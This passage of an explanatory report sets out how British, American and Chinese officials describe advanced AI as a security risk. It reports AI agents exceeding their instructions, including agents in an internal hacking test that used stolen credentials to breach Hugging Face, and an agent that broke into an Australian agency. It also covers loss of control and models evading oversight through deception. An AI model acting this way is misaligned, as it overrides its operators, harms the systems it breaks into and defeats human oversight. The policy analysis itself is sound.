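# How governments describe advanced AI as a risk to public safety and national security

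## What does it mean to call advanced AI a risk to national security?

Since 2023 governments have placed advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the dangers they plan for, alongside pandemics, terrorism and hostile states. Their warnings appear in risk registers, intelligence assessments, security strategies and speeches, and cover several worries. Criminals or foreign powers may use AI to do harm. AI systems may act in ways that nobody instructed. Essential services may come to depend on software that then fails, and rapid changes in work and information may unsettle a society even without an attack or failure. Officials describe these risks using a small set of terms from emergency planning and defence, which have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

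### Risk, threat and vulnerability

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a risk as "a situation involving exposure to detrimental impacts" and a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". A possible flood is therefore a risk, but it is a threat only if someone intends to cause it. Officials do not always keep to this distinction. The same assessment, which concerns AI systems that produce text, images and other content, warns that almost anyone could pose a threat "through malicious use, misuse or mishap", although a mishap involves no intent. The minister Pat McFadden used the word even more loosely in his foreword to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, where he wrote of "a sustained threat to our way of life" from long-term challenges that include climate change and plant pests.

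A vulnerability is a weakness that lets harm through, such as unpatched software or a hospital with no backup generator. American security agencies commonly combine these ideas in a formula, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adopts for AI:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them lowers the overall risk. Polio vaccination campaigns, for example, lowered the risk by greatly reducing the number of people the virus could infect, even though the virus still existed. The Federation, a think tank whose work on this report the Future of Life Institute funded, cautions that the formula is a rule of thumb, not a literal equation. Attackers adapt to defences, so the factors do not stay independent. AI complicates the formula further because a poorly supervised AI system is a weakness in the organisation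 that runs it, and also becomes a source of danger if it begins to act harmfully.

Emergency planners also separate risks by their speed. The UK Government calls a risk acute if it is a discrete event that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk is a long-running pressure that wears down the economy, communities or security, and it can make acute events more likely or more severe. AI can pose either kind of risk, such as a cyberattack on a power company (acute) or a gradual loss of trust in photographs and recordings (chronic).

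Public safety means protecting people from injury, illness and loss, which is the daily work of police forces, hospitals and regulators. National security means protecting the state's territory, institutions and ability to govern. The two overlap when harm to individuals grows so large that the state struggles to cope. One fraud with a cloned voice is a matter for the police, but a wave of them that made people stop trusting bank transfers would be a national problem. In its assessment of generative AI, the UK Government combined the two ideas in a single definition, "the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population", and left out military risks.

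Whether a danger counts as a national security risk usually depends on its scale. According to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary from a professional body for business continuity, a risk enters the British national register only if it would have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at a national level. That test gives special weight to critical national infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, health, finance and communications whose failure would endanger life or the working of the state.

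Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, so the date of an official document matters. British officials judged in their assessment of generative AI that the technology was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skill, AI models acted on the internet without being told to and used stolen or compromised credentials to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This does not refute the British judgement, which concerned other models and an earlier period, but it does make that judgement a poor guide to the present.

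The models in that test were working as AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal, with little human input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

### Where governments make the claim

A national risk register is a planning tool for emergencies. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment, written for resilience planners, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. BCI counts 89 risks in it, some malicious and some accidental. For each risk, officials describe a bad but plausible case, estimate its likelihood and impact, and set out what responders would need. They rate impact from one to five, and the UK Government's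 *Risk assessments* lists a pandemic at five and an earthquake at one.

An intelligence threat assessment warns about hostile actors. Analysts ask who wants to do harm, what those people can do and how their abilities are changing, so they have less to say about harm that nobody intends. The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment is a prominent public example. The British assessment of generative AI, which drew partly on intelligence, follows a similar pattern in places. It covered criminals and terrorists in turn, and predicted that terrorists' reliance on physical supply chains would continue to hinder sophisticated physical attacks.

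The UK Government published a National Security Strategy in June 2025, between the risk register in January and the analysis of chronic risks in July. Ministers use a security strategy to decide which dangers get money and staff. A danger's prominence in the strategy therefore reflects a political choice, and a minister may prioritise a modest danger because the state can do something about it.

Technical and scientific bodies produce another kind of document. Some, like the UK's AI Security Institute, test AI models themselves. Others review research on behalf of governments, as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did in a preliminary report of July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas of findings, from the state of the science to human rights and child safety. The panel warned that governments that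 wait for firm proof of a danger may have no time left to respond. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

Leaders also describe AI as a risk in speeches. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the UN General Assembly that an OpenAI agent acting out of control had broken into one of his country's government agencies that June. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes this as the first known case of a rogue AI attacking a government agency. A leader's announcement can quickly bring an incident to the world's attention, but listeners cannot check it as a specialist can check a test report. It is also an act of persuasion. Scholars of international relations call presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that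 exceptional measures become acceptable, "securitisation".

Government documents can describe the same danger in different ways. Suppose an AI system wrote a piece of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. An emergency planner wants to know how long a hospital would be offline and how many patients it would have to send elsewhere. The origin of the code hardly matters for that purpose, so the entry in a risk register may not mention AI at all. An intelligence analyst wants to know which gangs have the ransomware. A technical institute can report how often a model produces working code under test conditions, and a minister deciding on a strategy has to weigh the threat against other priorities, such as submarines and flood defences. The absence of AI from a register is therefore weak evidence that officials see no danger, and an alarmed speech is also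 weak evidence that any agency considers the danger highly likely.

### From an advance in AI to a disrupted country

Whatever the document, a claim that AI could disrupt a country has to complete a chain of four links:

1. **Capability or dependence.** An advance in AI enables someone to do something new, or leads an organisation to rely on a system in a new way.
2. **Opening.** This makes a harmful event possible, or a good deal more likely.
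3. **Event.** The event occurs.
4. **Disruption.** It interrupts essential services, public order or the state's authority.

Each link needs its own evidence. Researchers can measure a capability in a laboratory, and investigators can document an event and the disruption that followed. It is harder to establish whether the capability gives an attacker an opening, because that also depends on what else the attacker would need and what a defender might do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world. Inferring a national emergency directly from a test score therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

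The UK Government's analysis of chronic risks gives a partial example in a practice scenario for planners. In the scenario, advances in AI-designed ransomware make cyberattacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more cybersecurity staff, but there aren't enough to go around, and many firms remain exposed.

That scenario involves both a capability and an opening. There is some evidence for the capability. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence from before December 2025, found underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, which lower the skill an attacker needs. The opening comes from a shortage of trained people, which a government could reduce without regulating AI.

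The official scenario ends with firms "vulnerable to attacks". For an attack to happen, someone still has to choose a target, break in and avoid detection long enough to lock the data. Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their cyber operations, but are uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. To show that it has, a researcher would need to know how many attacks would have happened without AI.

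Suppose the victim is a laboratory that tests blood for a city's hospitals. If its staff restore the records overnight, the loss stays within the firm, but if the laboratory is offline for weeks and no other can take on the work, surgeons postpone operations and an essential service has failed. The disruption depends heavily on backups, spare capacity and the victim's place in the system. The Federation of American Scientists recounts how NotPetya, a piece of malicious software from 2017, spread automatically between connected networks and caused disruption far beyond its original target. This happened years before today's AI models existed. Because such attacks can cause this kind of disruption without any advance in AI, anyone who attributes an episode to AI has to show what difference the AI made.

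Chronic risks fit the chain less well because the "event" is a slow trend crossing a threshold. No one can name the day a weakening job market becomes a danger to public order. The chain can also loop, because a laboratory that pays the ransom helps to finance the next attack.

### The three groups in the International AI Safety Report

The most widely shared way to sort these dangers comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its mandate comes from the governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the printed list includes China but not the United States. The report makes no policy recommendations. It also states that including a risk does not necessarily imply that the risk is likely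 or severe, so a minister who cites a danger's inclusion in the report gives little evidence of its probability.

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, to loss of control. Systemic risks arise from the widespread use of AI, and the two they discuss are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. In EU law, "systemic risk" instead means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

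The groups overlap. Manipulation, for example, appears in all of them. A political campaigner can use AI to mislead voters, a companion app can make users dependent on it without anyone intending this, and an AI system outside human control might deceive the people trying to stop it. The groups also bring together professions that think in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes engineers who study accidents, security specialists who study attackers, and researchers who study AI systems with harmful aims of their own. All three call their subject "safety" but propose different tools for it.

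Loss of control is the entry that has changed most since the report appeared. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and wrote that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. In September, responding to the breach of Hugging Face, the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, defined it instead as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the Hindustan Times, Bengio said that a real system had that summer met all three conditions for losing control: its goal was misaligned, it was able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. This shift comes partly from new evidence and partly from the wording. A breach that people eventually stop falls short of the February definition, but it can still raise doubts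 about whether they could reliably stop the next one. Because Bengio leads both bodies, their agreement that the danger is serious should not count as two independent opinions.

Governments tend to describe the danger by how harm would come about. Four mechanisms recur in their documents, and they match the report's groups only roughly.

| Mechanism | Group in Bengio and colleagues | What the match covers |
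|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| AI systems acting beyond their instructions | Malfunctions | Loss of control, and failures of agents that people cannot interrupt in time |
| Dependence on automated systems and a few suppliers | Malfunctions and systemic risks | Unreliable output in high-stakes settings; people's tendency to trust automated results without checking them |
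| Social and economic instability | Systemic risks, with manipulation from malicious use | Loss of work, weaker personal autonomy, erosion of trust in information |

The match is poorest for dependence on suppliers, which has no chapter of its own in the international report. British officials had already raised this risk in their assessment of generative AI. They wrote that if critical functions come to run on such systems, the country may rely too heavily on supply chains that are opaque, potentially fragile and controlled by a few firms.

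## How do the British and American governments describe the risk?

In 2023 the British government's public risk register listed AI as a slow pressure on the country. By the end of 2026 the prime minister was warning that people might lose control of it. American officials began in 2023 with many of the same worries. But after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the White House described AI mainly as a race the United States had to win against China, even though US intelligence agencies wrote that people must keep control of AI. Neither government has kept to a single account, partly because registers, strategies and speeches have different purposes and partly because there are real disagreements about the risk.

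### Britain before the summer of 2026

The British government first listed AI in its public risk register in August 2023, three months before it hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. In a short entry, officials classed AI as a chronic risk and gave it no score for likelihood or impact. They mentioned two possible harms: more misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly. The loss of competitiveness, which later British documents often mention, could come from using too little AI as well as from using it carelessly.

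In the register's *Foreword*, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities "but also a number of risks". He did not name any of the risks. He added that this was the first public register to draw directly on the government's classified assessment, and that officials had left material out only for specific reasons such as national security. The entry on AI may therefore be short because officials had not worked out much by that summer, or because they chose not to publish what they had.

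The next edition, published in January 2025, covers acute risks and has no entry for AI. It lists an attack on the electricity network as a cyberattack, whatever tools the attackers use. This suggests that the government sees AI as something that can make other emergencies more likely or more severe, rather than as an acute risk in its own right.

The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) appeared in June under the prime minister of the time, Keir Starmer. Its authors defined national security broadly enough to include making the country "stronger, more sovereign and more competitive". Under that definition a weak economy is itself a security problem, so AI matters to the strategy as a source of strength as well as a danger. The strategy sets three aims for AI and other frontier technologies:

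- to build national capacity, including data, research, investment, talent and regulation
- to speed up adoption in key sectors
- to improve understanding of the national security risks.

Only the third is about danger, and it commits the government to studying the risks rather than reducing them. Elsewhere in the strategy, ministers rejected "a defensive crouch" in which the government would mainly manage risk. They also warned that a country without strength in science and frontier technology would lose its ability to generate wealth and might fall behind its adversaries. In this account, the disruption comes from a stronger rival pressuring a weaker Britain, and AI affects which country is stronger.

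### The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*

The UK government published detailed papers on the risks of frontier AI in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published a new analysis of 26 chronic risks in seven themes, with AI placed under technology and cyber security. The government described rapid progress in AI as an enduring challenge because it could outpace safety measures, make misuse easier, and disrupt society and the economy. The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, although officials noted that many of the risks apply to other systems too.

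Officials did not estimate how likely any of this was. They judged that the usual method, which scores an event for probability and impact, works less well for pressures that build slowly and affect one another. They relied instead on published research, scenario workshops and an exercise that mapped which risks would interact. They wrote that the analysis was "not about predicting the future". A reader therefore cannot tell whether "could" or "may" in the entry means a one-in-three chance or a one-in-a-thousand chance.

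The mapping exercise produced seven connections between AI and other risks. Two involve acute risks. AI could help attackers mount more sophisticated cyberattacks, and someone might use a frontier model to design a biological weapon. The other five involve chronic risks. Organised criminals could become more effective and harder to detect, and fraudsters could make their material more convincing and automate its production. Misinformation could become more persuasive. Biased data and lost jobs could deepen inequality, with vulnerable people suffering most. Global technology companies, which own most frontier AI tools, could become even more powerful.

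The entry describes each connection in only a sentence or so. It gives some support for the connections to crime, citing official publications on the use of AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, but no evidence for the connection to biological weapons.

Officials gave a fuller account of economic disruption. If businesses automate office work, fewer people may have jobs, and the government may collect less income tax. AI-generated disinformation could also increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who have lost work. In this scenario, AI makes the country less stable without an attack on any essential service. However, the officials wrote that AI might lead to people working alongside machines more than to full automation, and that the scale of job losses remained uncertain.

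The claim that safety measures may be outpaced has less support. Officials cited a 2023 government review that found the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months. Computing power is something developers put into their models. To show that safety measures were falling behind, officials would also have needed data on how quickly those measures were improving, and the entry has none.

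The entry also leaves out AI systems acting beyond their instructions, one of the four mechanisms that governments now discuss. Officials described the other three, which are people misusing AI, biased outputs and economic change. Within about a year, British ministers were warning mainly about systems acting beyond their instructions.

### Britain after the agent incidents

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, he had said little about AI until then. He let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet meetings and merged the technology department into the business department.

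Soon after the breach, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also asked whether developers had to report such incidents and how confident ministers were in the companies' safety tests.

Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave Parliament the government's description of the problem. He wrote that operators had given each agent a task, usually with details about its environment or rules to follow, and left it to run for hours or days with little or no further instruction. The agents took "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". Narayan attributed the reports of these incidents to OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, the government's testing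 body.

Narayan supported this with the institute's finding that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. A task's length is roughly the time a skilled person would need to complete it. At that rate, a one-hour limit would become a sixteen-hour limit in 20 months. The finding is good evidence that capability was growing quickly, but it does not show how often an agent will exceed its instructions, which depends on how developers train and confine it.

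Narayan described a growing capability and a set of real events, but did not claim that any of those events had disrupted an essential service in Britain. The kind of danger that a minister described to Parliament had changed, however. Nobody had set out to cause the harm, so these incidents were risks but not threats under the government's own definition.

Burnham's first comments were more balanced than his later ones. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that in the Commons in September he agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it could also help to keep the country safer. Shortly before, a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of the business committee that the safety and security of the British people was the government's "overriding priority".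 He said that ministers were considering the full range of possible interventions, but did not commit to any of them.

### Burnham's evidence of 30 November 2026

Burnham went much further before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months" (Associated Press, 2026).

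10 Downing Street's press release the next day, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, set out his reasoning. It describes AI systems taking over more of the work of building AI until people play little or no part in it. The systems then improve in ways people cannot fully understand, and nobody can guarantee control over the result.

Burnham's evidence for this came from conversations with the heads of AI laboratories and from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. He reported the institute's uncertainty fairly, telling MPs that it believed, without being sure, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. His own wording was less consistent. The Associated Press quoted him as saying "We're at the tipping point", while in the official release he said the world was approaching one. He gave no date or probability.

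Burnham was also vague about how a loss of control would harm the country. His most concrete domestic example was a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had enabled. Such an attack shows that public services are vulnerable, but it gives MPs little evidence about whether AI systems will soon build their successors.

As a remedy he proposed four "guardrails" for international agreement:

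- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Developers could carry out the first three proposals and inspectors could verify them, but the last is closer to a hope about the result. Burnham wanted the G20 group of large economies to adopt the proposals as a "Manchester Compact", and he set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. Alongside the proposals, he promoted the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which puts duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers. The bill would help Britain withstand an attack, but the duties that 10 Downing Street listed do not address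 how a developer trains or tests a frontier model.

### The United States from 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, covered fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost work as well as national security. Its most specific security provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of what such a model might do:

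- make it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically
- evade human control through deception.

The third example, which included the AI system itself among the dangers, came almost three years before Narayan's statement. Biden required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the work and share their safety test results. He also told agencies to assess how using AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failure or attack.

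In October 2024 Biden followed this with a memorandum for the national security agencies. He warned that the United States could lose ground to its competitors if those agencies adopted AI too slowly. He also directed government bodies to test how well frontier models could assist cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and how well they could act autonomously. Competition was therefore part of American AI policy before Trump's second term, and Biden treated it as part of the same task as testing.

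Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. In July 2025 his administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which is organised around innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan still has a section on the dangers of frontier models, including cyberattacks and weapons development. Government testers are to evaluate the models for these dangers, and to look for weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems from rival countries.

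The plan gives less weight to two of the earlier concerns, misinformation and loss of human control. It recommends removing references to misinformation from a federal guide to managing AI risks. Biden's order had described a model that escaped human control as a danger to the public. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, but it presents this unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to agencies using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

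### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The US intelligence agencies released the public threat assessment that Congress requires each year on 18 March 2026. It concentrates on the most direct and serious threats over roughly the next 12 months. Its three parts cover the homeland, technological challenges, and a range of other threats (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*).

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) listed the main concerns for the homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. It did not include AI, which it discussed alongside quantum computing in the chapter on technology. That chapter begins by describing leadership in emerging technologies as a source of global power.

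Most of the AI section follows from that starting point. The agencies wrote that leading in AI gives the United States the advantage of moving first, and that other powers' progress is challenging its economic competitiveness and national security. They named China as the most capable competitor and wrote that it aims to become the global AI leader by 2030. They also discussed advanced chips, which only a few regions can make. The harm they described is to the country's position in the world, and it would reach ordinary Americans later and indirectly.

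The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", but did not explain how people might lose that control. The agencies raised the subject again after listing military and intelligence uses of AI, such as choosing targets, designing weapons and operating uncrewed vehicles. They wrote that these uses carry risks from AI autonomy, and that engineers need to reduce those risks before anyone deploys the systems broadly. The context suggests that they were thinking at least partly of weapons and military tools, a narrower problem than the one Burnham described in November.

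The assessment is weakest on the link between AI and disruption at home. In the cyber chapter, the agencies warn that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups threaten critical infrastructure, and that ransomware groups are moving to faster, more numerous attacks, but they do not mention AI. In the technology chapter, they write only that AI could affect both cyber attack and defence.

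When the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the assessment to the Senate, she said in a prepared statement published by her office (ODNI, 2026) that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats and that defenders would use it too. As an example, she cited an operation in August 2025 in which hackers used an AI tool to extort money from government bodies, health care providers and emergency services in several countries. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the operation as run by China, but Gabbard attributed it only to "cyber actors". Who ran it matters because a foreign state, unlike a criminal gang seeking payment, may want to keep a hospital offline.

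Gabbard also spoke more strongly about control than the written assessment does. She said that people must remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". According to ODNI, the briefing represented the agencies' collective assessment, but she made this point in a single sentence and gave no example. The agencies had used information up to 14 March, months before the agent incidents that changed the discussion in London.

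American warnings about AI in disinformation and election interference had almost disappeared by 2026. In 2024, according to Defense One, the agencies warned that governments would use generative AI to repress critics abroad, and senior officials told Congress that it would make election interference easier. The 2025 assessment mentioned Russian deepfakes only briefly, and in 2026 neither the assessment nor the Senate hearing discussed the subject in any meaningful way. Defense One also noted the administration's dismantling of programmes against misinformation and the continuing warnings from European officials. The omission is consistent with a change in political priorities and is not evidence that the danger had declined.

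### President Trump on losing to China

Trump described the danger differently from his intelligence director. In September 2026 a reporter asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none, and that his concern was that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win in AI. Sanger and Volz report the exchange in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* and add that Trump believed the United States was well ahead of China.

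A few days later he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that he also called fears about AI a "hoax".

The case for his position is that AI will shape economic and military power, and that China would keep developing it if the United States slowed down. Slowing down would then give up the American lead without making the technology safer. The intelligence agencies support part of this case, because they also describe China as a capable rival with a stated aim of leading in AI. They did not rank the danger of losing the lead against the danger of losing control of the systems.

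An American lead in AI offers some protection against a hostile government with better AI, but little against AI agents that exceed their instructions. The agents that breached Hugging Face belonged to an American company. Gabbard had said in March that the widespread adoption of AI would pose risks even if China overtook the United States. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* suggested that an AI arms race could also make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse. If so, trying to win the race would increase the risk from misuse.

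### Contradictions inside each government

In Britain the main tension is between caution and speed. As technology secretary, Liz Kendall told business leaders in June that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other G7 country (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026). She mentioned the risks and argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. A government can promote and regulate a technology without contradiction, but faster adoption increases the number of organisations that a failure would affect, and safety measures may already be falling behind, according to the government's own analysis.

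The contrast was sharper in September. The day after Narayan's statement on the agent incidents, the MP Afzal Khan asked in a written question what the Department for Work and Pensions was doing about job losses (Khan and Western, 2026, *Employment*). Andrew Western answered for the department that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation", and pointed to training schemes and a new institute that would help the government respond to labour market shocks. He did not repeat the warning in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* that lost jobs could reduce tax revenue and feed mistrust of government.

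British ministers' approach to regulation also doesn't match the danger they describe. In February 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so that a health regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator deals with AI in banks. The agents that breached Hugging Face were running in a developer's internal test, outside the remit of regulators like these. The phrase "vast majority" leaves room for separate rules on frontier models, and by late September Narayan was not ruling out any option.

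In Washington, the president's position conflicts with that of almost everyone else. Earlier in the summer Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day safety review for new frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with calling the fears a hoax. Sanger and Volz quote Michael Garcia, a former official at the government's cybersecurity agency, on "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had telephoned Trump to object to possible new policies, some of which were then changed or dropped. Garcia left the agency in June, so he is better placed to describe the earlier months than the reaction to the summer's incidents.

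Other officials took a middle position. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration was trying to balance innovation and speed with keeping the technology away from adversaries, which covers misuse by a hostile country or group. He did not directly address agents that act beyond their instructions, although companies had disclosed several cases only weeks earlier.

Members of Congress from both parties have described the danger in terms closer to the British ones. FedScoop reports that ten representatives wrote to House leaders in September that the incidents had "profound implications for economic and national security". They asked for laws to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, and pointed out that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Days earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had argued that Congress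 was less qualified than the industry to write the rules, according to Common Dreams.

Two senators, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, later sent a similar appeal to the White House. Their letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the cyber threats that AI creates. They addressed it to Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton, who was also leading a new White House task force on "super intelligence", a problem that the president had dismissed weeks before.

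### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, the British risk register contained little more than a warning that AI might cause problems, but the government published fuller papers that October. Biden's executive order, issued the same month, listed weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control among the risks. By the end of 2026, Burnham was making human control central to British diplomacy, while Trump was rejecting the need for guardrails. The British analysis of 2025 still covered disinformation, but the American assessment had largely dropped it by 2026.

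The British government changed its description partly because ministers had real incidents to describe by September 2026. This new evidence cannot explain why the two governments diverged, since both had access to the same public reports. Much of the difference shown in the table below is therefore due to politics, particularly how each leader weighs the disadvantages of slowing down.

| | Britain | United States |
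|---|---|---|
| **Source of danger** | Criminals and hostile states, and increasingly AI systems that act beyond their instructions | For the president, China taking the lead; for the intelligence agencies, also hostile users and machines outside human control |
| **Who is harmed** | The public, through essential services, fraud, lost jobs and mistrust | Mainly the country's economic and military position; Gabbard also pointed to attacks on health care and emergency services |
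| **Main mechanism** | AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | A rival gains the economic and military advantages of leading in AI |
| **Stated remedy** | International guardrails, independent testing and stronger cyber defences | Staying ahead of China; the agencies add human control, while the president rejects further guardrails |

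## How do China, the European Union and other governments describe it?

British and American officials disagree about AI, but they mean roughly the same thing by national security. Chinese officials use the term more broadly to include the Communist Party's hold on power, which they rank above other security interests. The European Union (EU) regulates the most capable AI models as a possible danger to health, safety and society, and leaves national security to its member states. Chinese officials could therefore treat a wave of political deepfakes as an attack on the political system, while EU regulators would ask whether the developer had assessed its model properly.

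### Political security in China

Xi Jinping introduced the "overall national security outlook" in 2014. It extends security well beyond defence to fields such as the economy, culture, technology and information. The Chinese government set out its order of priorities in a white paper, 国务院新闻办公室's *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era", 2025). One section heading is an instruction to put political security first, which means above all the leadership of the Communist Party and the survival of the socialist system.

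Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, reviewed the doctrine's first ten years in an earlier article, *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. According to the introduction to the English translation, he counted the 2020 security law for Hong Kong among the main achievements and called for greater technological self-reliance. The doctrine can therefore cover both a law against subversion and a programme to make advanced chips at home.

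Chen applied the doctrine to AI in an article that the magazine of China's internet regulator posted on 13 September 2026. His ministry handles foreign intelligence and catches spies. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI.

Chen began with political risks, writing that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives were using deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". On this view, a loss of public faith in the system is itself a security harm, even if hospitals and power stations keep running. His description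 of the culprits is broad enough to include domestic critics as well as foreign agencies.

He listed five other risks. The financial news site 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) printed his account of each:

- **Cyberattacks.** Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attackers could now find software flaws in bulk and combine them automatically. He saw a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure.
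- **Spying and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and Chinese users give sensitive information to foreign AI products. Chen also warned that outsiders could take control of devices through open-source agent tools, such as one nicknamed "Lobster".
- **Foreign technology controls.** Countries with a lead in AI restrict exports and dominate technical standards in the name of national security.
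- **Strain on government and society.** Opaque algorithms and corrupted data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions can leave nobody clearly responsible, and the law lags behind.
- **Warfare.** AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and Chen gave the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel as an example.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. On political security, Chen reported that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that models there processed over 140 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day. These figures show how widely AI is used, but not how many rumours hostile groups produced or whether anyone believed them, and he named no particular campaign. His claim about cyberattacks has better support, because British government tests also found that frontier models were rapidly improving at hacking.

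Chen's complaint about technology controls concerns a rival's policy rather than something an AI system might do. American officials defend the same export controls as a way to protect their own country. Business Standard notes that the complaint echoed a July speech in which Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security. However, China's own doctrine also defines national security very broadly.

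The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a Financial Times report, noted that the article also did not warn of human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down. The danger of extinction dominated the American debate that week, and a day earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to moderate the pace of development. The omission does not show that Beijing rejects the possibility of losing control of AI, because a ministry responsible for catching spies can be expected to write about hostile actors, and other Chinese officials had been writing about loss of control for two years.

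### Loss of control in Chinese planning

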